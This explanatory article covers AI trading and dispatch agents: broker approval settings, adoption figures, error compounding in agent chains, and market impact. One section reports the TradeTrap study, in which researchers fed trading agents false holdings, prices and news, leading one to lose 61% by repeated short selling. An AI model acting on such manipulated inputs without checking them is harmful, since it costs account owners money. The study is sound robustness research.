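# Groups of AI agents that trade and route without human review: how they fail and how they are stopped

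## What these systems are and how far they are in use

An AI trading agent is a program built on an AI model, usually a large language model, that chooses trades and places them through software tools to pursue a goal set by a person. In a multi-agent system, several agents with different roles pass their results to one another. Large systems of this kind are often called "swarms". Logistics firms can build dispatch systems the same way, with agents that assign loads and reroute lorries. In both fields, the software can analyse data, choose an action and carry it out within seconds, often without anyone approving the individual action.

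Trading and routing were automated long before AI agents existed. For years, banks and funds have run software that trades in milliseconds, and the best-documented failures come from that software. AI agents have so far been used in academic tests and, since the spring of 2026, in a growing number of small accounts holding real money. A failure in one of these settings is only partial evidence about the others, because the software, the amounts of money and the safeguards differ.

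Colin Edsman, a hairstylist and stay-at-home father, runs three trading agents from a laptop at home, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Hannah Erin Lang that the Hindustan Times carried. The agents use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Alex scans the market for promising stocks and exchange-traded funds, Sarah checks the open positions each day before the close, and Elena writes a weekly performance report. The money is in an account at the American broker Robinhood, separate from Edsman's other investments. He told Lang that the agents were outperforming most of the accounts he runs himself, but the article gives neither the returns nor the period.

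### From price data to an executed order

One sample instruction in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* is to buy $100 of ROAR, a placeholder stock, every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day. A customer's agent would carry this out through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents act in outside software. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools that the broker offered through this connection in its early months, most of them for looking up information.

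The agent first calls a tool that returns the current quote and the previous day's closing price. If ROAR closed at $20.50 and now trades at $20.01, it has fallen by 2.4% and the condition holds. A second call returns the cash available in the account. A third call shows whether the broker trades fractions of this share, which matters because $100 buys slightly less than five shares. The agent can then simulate the order to check for warnings. After that, it either waits for the customer's consent or places the order.

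The price the customer pays depends on the order book, the list of offers to buy and sell waiting at an exchange. Suppose buyers are bidding $20.00 for 400 shares of ROAR, while sellers are asking $20.02 for 200 shares and $20.03 for another 300. The two-cent gap between the best bid and the best ask is the bid-ask spread. Anyone who buys at $20.02 and immediately sells at $20.00 loses two cents per share.

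A market order takes whatever price is available, so the buyer is almost sure to get the shares but unsure of the price. A market order for five shares fills at $20.02 each. One for 400 shares takes the 200 on offer at $20.02 and another 200 at $20.03, for an average price of $20.025. A limit order sets the worst price the buyer will accept, so the buyer is almost sure of the price but may not get all the shares. With a limit of $20.02, the same buyer gets 200 shares straight away, and the order for the remaining 200 joins the book as the new best bid, where it may never be filled.

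Shares in one company usually trade in many places, including several exchanges, private trading venues, and dealers who fill small investors' orders themselves. An order router is software that splits an order and sends the parts to these venues. None of Robinhood's ten tools lets the agent choose a venue, so the broker does so after the agent has placed the order. The agent can check the order's status and cancel it while it is still open. Once the order is filled, the agent can't cancel it and can only reverse it with a second trade, which means paying the spread again.

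Developers can put further steps between the AI model and the broker. FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood* describes a trading-agent framework in which the model only proposes orders. The framework runs a risk check on each proposal and sends those that pass to Robinhood for review. It submits an order only if the operator has enabled live trading for that agent and turned on execution on the server. The server setting is off by default, so a new installation reads the real portfolio, gets proposed orders from the model, puts them through review and records them all as skipped.

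### Rerouting a lorry

A dispatch system follows a similar sequence with different data. It uses each lorry's position and capacity, a traffic feed, the list of deliveries with the hours when each customer accepts them, and the legal limits on the driver's hours. It acts by sending a new route to the driver's screen.

For example, a lorry has two deliveries left at 10:00, and each takes 20 minutes to unload. The supermarket is 40 minutes away and accepts goods until noon. The pharmacy accepts them until 11:30 and is 25 minutes beyond the supermarket, or 50 minutes from the lorry by another road. The lorry is due at the supermarket at 10:40 and at the pharmacy at 11:25. Then the traffic feed reports a closed road, and the drive to the supermarket now takes 70 minutes. If the driver keeps to the plan, the lorry reaches the pharmacy at 11:55, 25 minutes too late. If the software swaps the stops,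 the lorry reaches the pharmacy at 10:50 and the supermarket at 11:35, and both deliveries are on time.

A lorry with ten stops can make them in 3,628,800 different orders, and a dispatcher with a fleet must also decide which lorry takes which load. Mathematicians call this the vehicle routing problem. Conventional dispatch software searches for a plan with a low score, typically driving time plus a penalty for lateness, and discards plans that overload a lorry or break the rules on drivers' hours. An AI agent can use this software rather than replace it. For example, it can read a message from a pharmacy that the loading bay is shut until one o'clock, change the delivery hours in the data, run the software again and send the result to the driver.

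A trade cannot be called back once it has executed, whereas a dispatcher who notices a bad route within a few minutes can still call the driver back, although the distance already driven is wasted.

### Agents and conventional algorithms

In conventional algorithmic trading, people write the rules in advance. A programmer who turned the ROAR instruction into code would have to decide whether to measure the 2% from yesterday's close or from today's highest price, how often to check the price, and whether to buy again while it stays down. The program does the same thing every time it receives the same data, and a colleague can read the code to find out what it will do.

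An AI agent may receive only the English sentence. It then has to settle the open questions while it runs, and it may settle them differently on another day. For example, an agent that checks the price every ten minutes makes 39 checks in a regular American trading day of six and a half hours. If ROAR stays more than 2% down throughout, and the agent takes "every time" to mean every check, it buys $3,900 of the stock when the customer may have wanted $100.

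Some instructions can't be turned into fixed rules beforehand. Another of Robinhood's sample instructions tells the agent to go through news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. The model has to decide which companies count as little-known and which belong to the supply chain.

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes the conventional quantitative model as one that predicts a price or a return and offers no explicit chain of reasoning. A trading agent often runs a loop instead, in which it takes in market information, stores what happened before, reasons about a decision, trades, and learns from the outcome. The model can therefore choose how to get from the forecast to the order, a step previously handled, in most cases, by code that people had written. Many investment firms already used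 machine-learning models whose workings nobody could easily read, so opacity does not distinguish agents from the older approach.

Xia and colleagues count 80 of the 185 studies as having tested a system that output an actual order, position or allocation, whether on past prices, in simulation or in live trading. Only 47 of these report explicit transaction costs, so the profits in the other 33 are hard to compare with those of an account that pays the spread on every trade.

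Many set-ups mix the two approaches. Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor whom Lang also interviewed, has an agent on OpenAI's Codex that searches options-trading data for large, aggressive purchases and scores them on several factors. Before it buys, it checks the best candidate against a list of criteria. An investor can also ask an AI model to write a trading program and then run it as ordinary software. The model's judgement is then built into the program's rules, which people can test before the program trades with real money.

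### What the brokers let agents do without approval

Human approval means that a person must accept an action before the software executes it. With human monitoring, the action goes ahead unless the person watching steps in. Robinhood offers both, depending on the kind of agent.

The broker Robinhood opened its platform to outside agents on 27 May 2026, at first for shares only. Robinhood (2026) told customers that they could monitor an agent by getting a notification of every trade and following its activity as it happened, and could disconnect it with a tap. On approval of trades, it said only that agents would show a preview of an order "when appropriate". The company warns on its support pages that an agent can trade without confirmation if its owner has told it to act without asking. An outside agent can trade only in its own dedicated account, but it can read the balances, positions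 and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts.

On 29 September the company announced Robinhood Agents, which customers set up inside its app without connecting any outside software. Robinhood (2026) states that the setting requiring approval of each trade appears during setup, "defaults to on" and can be changed at any time. Its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, confirms the default. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, described confirmation as opt-in, but the company is the better source on its own product's settings. The default did not extend to outside agents. As late as November the comparison site Finder noted that approvals for them were still rolling out and that some customers did not have them.

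Robinhood has also announced Loops, standing instructions that an agent repeats around the clock. One of the company's examples is a strategy that looks for opportunities overnight. With approvals on, those orders wait until the customer approves them in the morning, which gives customers who want to trade overnight a reason to turn approvals off. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer bears the losses whether approvals are on or off.

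Other brokers have made similar moves. Moomoo introduced agentic trading in April 2026, a month before Robinhood, and Webull lets customers connect outside agents too. Roberts also lists eToro, Public and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. According to Finder, Webull's agents can trade futures, which Robinhood's could not yet do in November.

### How many people use them

The number of agent accounts at Robinhood has risen quickly from zero. The Information, a technology news site, reported in early July that the company had put the figure at more than 70,000. In its second-quarter results, Robinhood reported nearly 100,000 customers with such accounts, holding over $100 million in total, or roughly $1,000 each. By late September the number had passed 150,000, about 0.5% of the broker's roughly 29 million customers. Finder later put the number at about 200,000, with more than $1.6 billion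 in trades.

The first 150,000 accounts were all opened before the in-app agents were available, when customers could only use an outside agent. The approval default therefore did not apply to these accounts at sign-up. The totals also don't show how many of these customers approve each trade, how many let the agent act alone, or how many opened an account but did little with it.

Robinhood says that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account across 150,000 accounts. Roberts wrote that agents were transacting that often, but looking up a quote also counts as using a tool, and the single purchase of ROAR described above took at least five uses, so the number of trades must be far smaller.

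Neil McDonald, Moomoo's chief executive in the United States, has higher expectations. He told Lang that agents could execute about 20% of the brokerage's trading volume by the end of 2026. McDonald has a product to promote, and his estimate covers only Moomoo's volume, which is a small part of the market's.

Figures for professional firms are vaguer. The main survey is *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. Its 628 respondents in 151 countries included 203 financial technology companies and 149 traditional institutions, according to FinTech Global's *FinTechs dominate customer-facing AI use cases*. The university's summary, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), puts the share of firms "already experimenting with agentic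 AI" at 52%. The centre's executive director, Bryan Zhang, went further, saying that agentic systems "have crossed into the mainstream", as quoted in Cambridge Network's *Cambridge report finds AI integration gap and risks in financial services*. "Experimenting" is the safer description, because a single pilot project is enough to count as an experiment, so the figure doesn't show that half of the industry operates agents. The figure also covers agentic AI in general, and the industry's most mature use of AI, according to the same summary, is software engineering, not trading.

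Professional traders expect a slower change. In November 2026 the trade publication Risk.net reported that traders thought the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). Their view is compatible with the growth at Robinhood. An agent that empties an average account there costs its owner about $1,000, whereas a professional trader's order can run to millions, often of other people's money.

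## How specialised agents divide a decision, and how errors and delays add up

Trading systems with several AI agents often copy the organisation of an investment firm. *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes one with four analysts, two opposing researchers, a trader, a risk team and a fund manager. AI agents fill every role, including the fund manager, which gives the final approval.

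### From four analysts to one order

Suppose the system must decide whether to buy ROAR, the placeholder stock that trades at about $20. The four analysts start at the same time. The fundamentals analyst reads financial statements, earnings reports and records of company insiders' share trades. The sentiment analyst reads social media, the news analyst reads news and government announcements, and the technical analyst calculates indicators from past prices and trading volumes. Each writes a short report with key figures and a recommendation, and stores it in a record that all the agents can read.

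The analyst can already make errors at this stage. If ROAR's accounts are in thousands of dollars and the analyst misses the heading that says so, it will report a profit of $4.2 million as $4,200. It may also report the correct profit but leave out that most of it came from selling a warehouse, and the conclusion drawn from the figure will then be wrong.

Two researchers then read the analysts' reports and debate for a set number of rounds, one arguing for buying and the other against. Another agent, the facilitator, reads the debate, picks the stronger side and stores the result. Because the researchers work from the reports rather than the company's accounts, the $4,200 can go uncorrected however many rounds they debate. If the facilitator stores only the winning side, the trader can't tell a narrow win from a clear one.

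The trader decides whether to buy, sell or hold, how much and when, and writes down its reasons. Units can get mixed up at this step. An instruction to buy "200" of ROAR means $200 worth, or about ten shares, if the number is in dollars, but about $4,000 worth if it is in shares.

Three risk agents, one inclined to take risks, one cautious and one neutral, discuss the trader's plan and adjust it to the account's limits. If they take the cash balance from the trader's report instead of asking the broker, they repeat any mistake in it. The fund manager reads their discussion, makes the last changes and approves the order. By then, every step since the technical analyst's report has added to the age of the price it contains.

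Xiao and colleagues compare long conversations between agents to the game of telephone, in which a message changes a little each time someone repeats it, so their agents pass on structured reports and converse freely only in debates. A report with a field for profit makes the figure harder to omit but doesn't prevent an agent from entering the wrong one. *Vibe-Trading* (2026) argues that financial data must also keep its conventions, timing and origin from one step to the next, and that the software around the agents must ensure this. Each agent would then receive ROAR's profit with its unit, the quarter it refers to and the filing it came from.

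Strict formats can also cause failures. *MASLab* (2025), a comparison of multi-agent methods, looks at one system that did unusually badly with a small AI model. On two of three question sets, more than half of its failures were answers in the wrong format. A badly formatted order will usually fail to execute, which is safer than executing a well-formatted order for the wrong amount.

Xiao and colleagues tested their system on prices from January to March 2024. It gained 26.6% trading Apple shares, while an investor who held them lost 5.2%. On Amazon it gained 23.2%, against 17.1% for holding. The researchers limited the test to three months because each prediction took 11 AI model calls and more than 20 tool calls. The ratio of return to risk was so high that they rechecked the calculations, and they attributed the high ratio to a period with few setbacks. Their table gives an annualised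 return of 30.5% for Apple, but 26.6% in three months compounds to more than 150% in a year, so one figure is wrong or follows an unusual definition.

Tests like this one are common in the field. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmarking study which found that some financial research used short test periods when prices were rising, as well as test data that had leaked into the models' training. Xia and colleagues examined 80 systems and found that only 50 had a reported split that kept the test period separate in time. The TradingAgents test also lacked a comparison with a single agent that had the same data, so its results can't show whether dividing the work helped. Xiao and colleagues compared their system with holding the shares and with four rule-based strategies.

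### The reliability of a chain

Suppose that a decision passes through five steps, and that each step is right 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five are right is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

or 90.4%. About one decision in ten therefore contains at least one error. With 11 steps, one for each model call in a TradingAgents prediction, the chance falls to 80.1%. For a five-step chain to be right 99% of the time, each step would have to be right 99.8% of the time.

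Not every error costs money. An analyst can get ROAR's profit slightly wrong without changing the decision to buy. Errors are also rarely independent, since agents that use the same AI model tend to misread the same ambiguous sentence. Their errors then cluster in the same decisions, which leaves more decisions free of error. In the extreme case, where the five steps are always either all right or all wrong, 98% of decisions are right. But the remaining 2% are harder to catch, because no agent disagrees and an agent that checks the result may make the same error.

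### When a second opinion helps

A second opinion is useful if it can be right where the first was wrong. Suppose three agents read ROAR's accounts separately, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 97.2% of the time. If all three instead rely on one analyst's report and the report is wrong, they will probably all give the same wrong answer. The two researchers in TradingAgents take their figures from the same analysts' reports, so their debate can expose a weak argument but cannot correct a wrong figure in those reports.

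Debate can also lead a group away from a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases from tests in which agents estimated probabilities. In one, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones made a confident estimate from weak evidence they hadn't checked. In the third, agents trying to agree settled on an estimate near the middle. Three cases are too few to show how often these failures happen.

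*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares teams of agents with a single agent, which the TradingAgents test did not do. The researchers ran nine AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, alone and in four kinds of team, for a total of 260 combinations. They kept the instructions, tools and total computing budget the same, so the agents in a team had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself.

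In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns, checks and combines the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another. A hybrid team has both a coordinator and direct messages between agents. The table gives the results for a set of financial tasks, a set of planning tasks and all six sets together. A turn is one round of reasoning and response.

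| Set-up | Financial tasks, compared with a single agent | Planning tasks, compared with a single agent | Success rate, all six sets | Turns per task | Extra-work factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | – | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | +57% | −70.0% | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | +74.5% | −41.5% | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | +80.8% | −50.3% | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
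| Hybrid | +73.1% | −39.1% | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The financial tasks were entry-level analyst work and did not include trading. Single agents succeeded at 34.9% of them and centralised teams at 63.1%. A single agent worked through its sources one after another, whereas in a team one agent could read the news while another read the company's filings and a third examined the effects on its operations.

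The planning tasks came from the video game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and make the object in three turns. The teams split this into unnecessary subtasks and spent their budget on messages. The work of the four analysts in TradingAgents resembles the financial tasks because they can do it in parallel. The later steps, from the trader to the risk team to the fund manager, depend on one another like the planning steps, so the study gives less reason to expect a benefit from dividing them among agents.

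Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make results worse where a single agent already succeeded about 45% of the time. This finding held up best in their statistical checks. The study used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models do better on their own, so the gain from extra agents on financial tasks may well be smaller today.

The last column of the table shows how much extra computing work came from failures between agents, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the records of the runs. The factor of 17.2 for independent teams, compared with 4.4 for centralised ones, therefore does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. When the researchers counted failed tasks instead, the ratio was only about 1.1 to 1.3. The success rates in the table give a similar ratio of 1.18, since independent teams failed at 63.0% of tasks and single agents at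 53.4%. The extra-work factor also had no statistically significant effect on success once the researchers accounted for their other measures of coordination.

Coordinators were better at catching omissions than wrong numbers, which matters for trading because an order consists mostly of numbers. Agents failed to use a fact they had already established at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2% without coordination and 8.3% with a coordinator. Numerical drift, in which rounding or unit errors put a result more than 5% off, fell less, from a range of 20.9% to 24.1% down to 18.3%. In hybrid teams it rose to 26.4%.

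Teams in which agents checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents overall, and 31.4% fewer on the financial tasks. A 31.4% reduction would lower the failure rate of the five-step chain from 9.6% to 6.6%.

A better coordinator does not make up for weak agents below it. In a further test on web research, centralised teams with strong workers did better than those with a strong coordinator. Wu and Lepetit (2026) draw the same lesson for finance in *Agentic AI for Financial Applications*, a survey from the asset manager Amundi. They add that more elaborate coordination doesn't necessarily improve results, partly because false statements spread from one agent to the next. They conclude that people still need to verify the output.

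### Failures in recorded runs

In 2025 Cemri and colleagues sorted failures in the logs of existing multi-agent systems into 14 types, which form the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The taxonomy draws on 1,642 runs from seven systems, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an AI model labelled the runs and that its labels agreed closely with those of human experts.

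MAST sorts the failures into three groups. Design failures include unclear instructions and badly defined roles. Failures between agents include an agent ignoring what another has told it, or acting against its own stated reasoning. For example, a trader might argue for holding ROAR in its report and then place an order to buy. In verification failures, the agents stop too early or miss an error when they check the result. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares as 42% for design, 37% for failures between agents and 21% for verification, based on a smaller set of just over 200 runs.

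The systems in MAST include AutoGen, ChatDev and CrewAI, none of which is a trading system, so these percentages can't be applied directly to trading. But they suggest that a better final check would still not prevent many failures, because unclear instructions and bad handovers cause problems much earlier. Cemri and colleagues concluded, in a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), that better AI models would not be enough to remove all these failures.

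The agents in MAST share a workspace, but agents from different companies, such as a customer's agent and a data provider's agent, usually keep separate records. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists the failures that this separation causes or worsens. An agent may never find out that another agent could have done part of the job, or the job may change in scope as it passes from one agent to another.

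Instructions can also get lost as agents pass work to each other. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) proposes a way to measure how quickly a false belief spreads through a group of agents, and how far a constraint travels before they forget it. For instance, a customer may tell the system never to put more than 10% of the account into one stock. If the analysts receive this rule but don't repeat it in their reports, the trader may choose the size of the order without knowing about the limit.

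### Agents with a wrong record of their holdings

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when one part of a trading system receives false information. They replayed the October prices of about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index and gave two agents $5,000 each in simulated money. One agent chose its own tools and steps, while the other followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and execution. They changed one thing at a time and left out fees and slippage, the gap between the expected price and the price obtained.

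The worst result came from a false record of holdings. Each time the fixed-sequence agent checked, the record showed that it owned the same number of shares, so it kept selling. The account allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares), which loses money if the price rises. Prices rose, and the account fell by 61%, to about $1,929. With a correct record, the same agent gained 0.9%.

The other agent saw a holding of zero after every purchase and kept buying. Its largest holding reached 63% of the account, compared with 39% when the record was correct. Because the stock it kept buying went up, it gained 9.8% over the month instead of 7.8%, so a customer who looked only at the profit would have preferred the agent with the fault.

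In a separate test with false prices, the agent that chose its own steps sold everything one day, then did nothing the next because, it said, it still held nine Apple shares. Yan and colleagues had not altered its holdings in this test, so the agent had lost track of them on its own. False news had a less dramatic effect. The same agent returned 5.3% for the month with false stories and 11.6% with real ones.

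These were deliberate manipulations in a single month of mostly rising prices, so the size of the losses is weak evidence of how an ordinary account would perform. But an accidental fault could produce the same wrong number, for example if the connection to the broker failed and the software kept showing the last holding it had received. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) extends the work on robustness to 15 academic trading systems, including TradingAgents.

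### How far the price moves while the agents work

Agents that make no errors can still act on an old price. If the price changes from one moment to the next are independent, their variances add up. The variance then grows in proportion to time, and the typical size of the move, its standard deviation, grows with the square root of time. For a stock with a daily volatility of 2% and a trading session of 6.5 hours, or 23,400 seconds, the typical move during a wait of t seconds is

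2% × √(t / 23,400)

The price typically moves about 0.04% during a 10-second wait and about 0.14% during a two-minute wait. The second wait is twelve times as long, but the typical move is only about three and a half times as large. For ROAR at $20, the typical move is 0.8 cents after 10 seconds and 2.9 cents after two minutes, and the second figure is more than its two-cent spread. A typical two-minute move changes the value of a $1,000 order by $1.43 and that of a $10 million order by more than $14,000.

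During a random delay, the price is about as likely to move in the buyer's favour as against them, so the delay costs nothing on average. Delay becomes expensive when other traders act sooner on the same information. If good news about ROAR is public, the price rises while the researchers are still debating. The formula also spreads volatility evenly across the day, but real prices move more around news, when agents are most likely to trade.

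Conventional trading software can react within milliseconds. A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens. The runs in the study by Kim and colleagues had an average budget of 4,800 tokens. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, a model would take 48 seconds to write that many, and ROAR's price would typically move by 0.09% in that time. Running agents at the same time shortens the wait, but the trader can't begin until the researchers have finished. Centralised teams also needed almost four times as many turns as a single agent.

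A delay of 48 seconds hardly matters when the system makes one decision a day, as in the TradingAgents test, but it makes the system too slow to trade on a price difference that lasts a second.

In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much accuracy a trading agent should give up for speed. Their simulation, HFTBench, replays market data second by second. When the bid-ask spread widens enough, the competing agents start deciding what to do. The simulated exchange ranks them by response time and gives the faster ones better prices.

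Kang and colleagues made the models faster by storing their numbers with less precision. Using 8 bits for each number instead of 16 can double the speed with almost no loss of quality. Using 4 bits can make a model four times as fast, but its answers often become much worse. The researchers therefore used 4 bits only in the parts of the model that tolerated it best and 8 bits elsewhere. Moderate increases in speed raised the daily yield, but further increases lowered it because the agent made too many bad decisions. The best mixture improved the daily yield by up to 26.52%.

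The same researchers also tested agents on the video game *Street Fighter*, where speed mattered more because a simple move made in time was often enough to win. In trading, small models reacted quickly but often misread the market. The exact balance between speed and accuracy in HFTBench depends on the formula the researchers chose for rewarding fast agents. The trading agents also competed with one another rather than with conventional software that reacts in milliseconds, so the test can't show that a faster language model would make money at these speeds in a real market.

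Another option is to keep the model out of the time-critical step. The model can take several minutes to set a target price and a maximum amount, and ordinary code can then watch the market and place the order as soon as the market reaches that price. This only works if the reasons for the trade still hold when the code acts, so the instruction needs an expiry time.

### Timeouts, duplicate orders and conflicting positions

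A program can't wait forever for a reply, so developers set a timeout, after which it stops waiting. Suppose an agent sends an order for $100 of ROAR and receives no answer within ten seconds. The order may never have reached the broker, it may be waiting in the order book, or the broker may have filled it but the confirmation was lost. Sending the order again is correct in the first case but risks buying $200 of ROAR in the other two.

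Developers can prevent this by giving each order a unique number, so that the broker's system rejects a second order with the same number. Ordinary code should create the number once for each decision and reuse it for every retry. If the AI model starts again after a timeout, it may produce a new number and perhaps a slightly different amount, and the broker's system will treat the order as new. The agent can also look up the status of the original order before retrying.

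*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 documented agent failures in live use, including endless retries and runaway loops. The catalogue covers AI agents in general, not only those that trade.

If the risk team doesn't answer within 30 seconds, the system can cancel the trade or go ahead without the answer. Developers have to decide which in advance, because many answers may be late at once in a fast market.

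An agent can also act on a position that another agent has already changed. Suppose an account holds 100 shares of ROAR, and its owner has set a limit of 200. At 10:00:00 two agents both read the position and see room for another 100 shares. Each buys 100, and the account ends up with 300. If each had sold 100 instead, an account that allows short selling would have ended up short by 100 shares. Two dispatch agents can make the same mistake with a lorry if both see it as free and each assigns it a load.

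In these examples, each agent acts correctly on the information it has. *The Ineliminable Anchor* likewise argues that accidents can happen in automated systems generally even when every component works as designed. Testing each agent separately would not reveal the problem. The problem also tends to get worse as agents keep working, because their information diverges. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which the agents' pictures of their surroundings overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions.

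The standard remedy is to keep one official record of the position, with a version number that goes up at every change. Each order includes the version number the agent read. If both agents read version 12 and one buys, the record moves to version 13, and the software rejects the other agent's order because it refers to version 12. That agent must read the position again and reconsider, which may take another 48 seconds, and the position may change again in that time.

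A faster arrangement lets ordinary code calculate how many shares to buy. Each agent asks for a total holding of 200 shares instead of ordering 100 more. The code handles the requests one at a time, looks up the current holding and buys only the difference, so the second request leads to no purchase. The code also has to count orders that the market has not yet filled, or it will buy the same difference twice.

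## Slippage and market impact: how a correct decision loses money in execution

A group of agents can make the right decision, order the right number of shares and still lose money, because the price often changes before or during the purchase. One cause of this slippage is market impact, the part of a price change that results from the trade itself.

### From the decision to the price paid

Suppose ROAR's best bid is again $20.00, and sellers are offering 2,000 shares at four prices. An agent sends a market order for 1,500 shares.

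| Price | Shares on offer | Shares bought | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20.02 | 200 | 200 | $4,004 |
| $20.03 | 300 | 300 | $6,009 |
| $20.05 | 500 | 500 | $10,025 |
| $20.10 | 1,000 | 500 | $10,050 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,500 | $30,088 |

The agent pays $20.059 a share on average, almost four cents more than the best offer it saw. The cheapest remaining offer is $20.10, so the next buyer pays more too.

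Now suppose that the midpoint between bid and ask was $19.99 when the agents decided to buy, and rose to $20.01 while they finished their checks. The shares would have cost $29,985 at the earlier midpoint, so the agent paid $103 extra. The delay added $30, or two cents a share. Buying at the ask instead of the midpoint added $15, which is half the bid-ask spread on each share. The other $58 is market impact, because the order used up the cheaper offers. Traders call the whole difference the implementation shortfall, which the teaching notes *Optimal Execution* define as the execution price minus the midpoint at the time of the decision.

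Faster agents could have saved some of the $30 but none of the $58. A $100 order for ROAR, by contrast, buys about five shares from the first offer and has no noticeable impact, so the owner of an average agent account at Robinhood pays mainly for the spread and delay. Impact matters to large funds, and to small accounts when many of them buy the same stock at once.

The visible order book does not reliably predict the cost of a large order. New sellers may appear once a large buy order raises the price, and existing sellers may cancel their orders. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) cites Weber and Rosenow's earlier finding that such reactions reduced the actual impact well below the impact predicted from the visible book.

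### The square-root law

Investors usually split a large order into many small ones and trade them over minutes, hours or days. Researchers call the whole a metaorder. They have found that its average impact follows a simple formula:

I ≈ Yσ√(Q/V)

Here I is the relative change in price from the start to the end of the metaorder, Q is the number of shares in it, and V is the number of shares the whole market trades in a day. The daily volatility σ is the typical size of a day's price move, and Y is a number without units, usually close to 1.

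Quadrupling the size of an order only doubles its price impact, but it multiplies the total impact cost by eight, because the buyer pays twice as much impact per share on four times as many shares. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, note that impact also grows with the square root of the quantity traded while the metaorder is in progress. The buyer therefore pays less impact on the early shares and the full impact, I, only on the last ones, for an average of two-thirds of I per share.

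The most thorough test is Sato and Kanazawa's *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024), which tracked individual trading desks in all liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They estimated the exponent, which is 0.5 for a square root and 1 for a straight line, for each stock before and after the exchange changed its system in 2015. The 2,299 estimates averaged 0.489. A simulation with a true exponent of exactly 0.5 gave the same average and almost the same spread, so chance can explain nearly all the variation between stocks. Y averaged 0.842.

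Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tested the law on Apple shares using Nasdaq data from December 2024 to August 2025. The data didn't identify traders, so he treated runs of trading dominated by buyers or by sellers as metaorders. He found 1,012 of them in the first 20 days and averaged their impact by size. A square root explained 95% of the variation between the averages and a straight line explained 20%, but there were only four averages. His estimate of Y was 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for other people's trades that the method counts as part of the same order. The study covers one stock and comes from one independent researcher, so it adds only a little to the Tokyo evidence.

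Nobody has settled why the law holds. Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, derives it from the fact that price changes are hard to predict. If that is true both with and without an investor's trades, the effects of those trades must add up like random steps, whose typical total grows with the square root of their number. Bouchaud and colleagues object that this gives the typical size of a fluctuation, while the law describes an average move in the direction of the order. They also find it implausible that the market can recognise which anonymous trades come from the same investor, as Bonart's argument requires. On one reading of that argument, a large order that comes long after the investor's previous one should not follow the law. Bouchaud and colleagues, who work at the hedge fund Capital Fund Management, write that the firm's data do not seem to agree with this prediction, though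 they intend to check again.

The dispute matters to an agent's developer because a pattern with no agreed cause may fail when conditions change. The law also describes averages, so it is little help in understanding an event such as the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes.

### Ten agents with the same idea

Take a stock with a daily volatility of 2%, and set Y to 1. An agent wants to buy 1% of the day's trading volume. Before sending the order it estimates the impact:

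2% × √0.01 = 0.2%

Nine other agents, run by different people, reach the same conclusion on the same day, and each gets the same estimate of 0.2%. Together they buy 10% of the volume:

2% × √0.10 ≈ 0.63%

Every agent has applied the formula correctly, yet the price moves more than three times as far as any of them predicted. If $1 billion of the stock trades in a day, each agent is buying $10 million worth. It would pay about $13,000 in market impact if it traded alone, but it pays about $42,000 because the others are buying too.

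The calculation assumes that the ten orders act as one large order. If each order had its own separate impact, the ten effects of 0.2% would add up to 2%, instead of 0.63%. *Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption on about 7.7 million metaorders that institutional investors placed in American shares between January 2007 and June 2010. It fitted a formula that included both possibilities and found that the total of the orders explained prices best. Purchases and sales offset each other in this total, so five agents buying and five selling equal amounts would have no impact on average.

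The ten agents are at the upper edge of the range where the law holds. In Bucci and colleagues' data, it held reasonably well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume. Above that, impact levelled off or even fell, possibly because investors buy more when the price is dropping. Even the best-fitting formula explained only about 0.35% of the variation in daily price changes. Other news can easily hide an impact of 0.63% on any given day, so an agent that looks only at its own trades may need a great many of them to notice that its estimates are too low.

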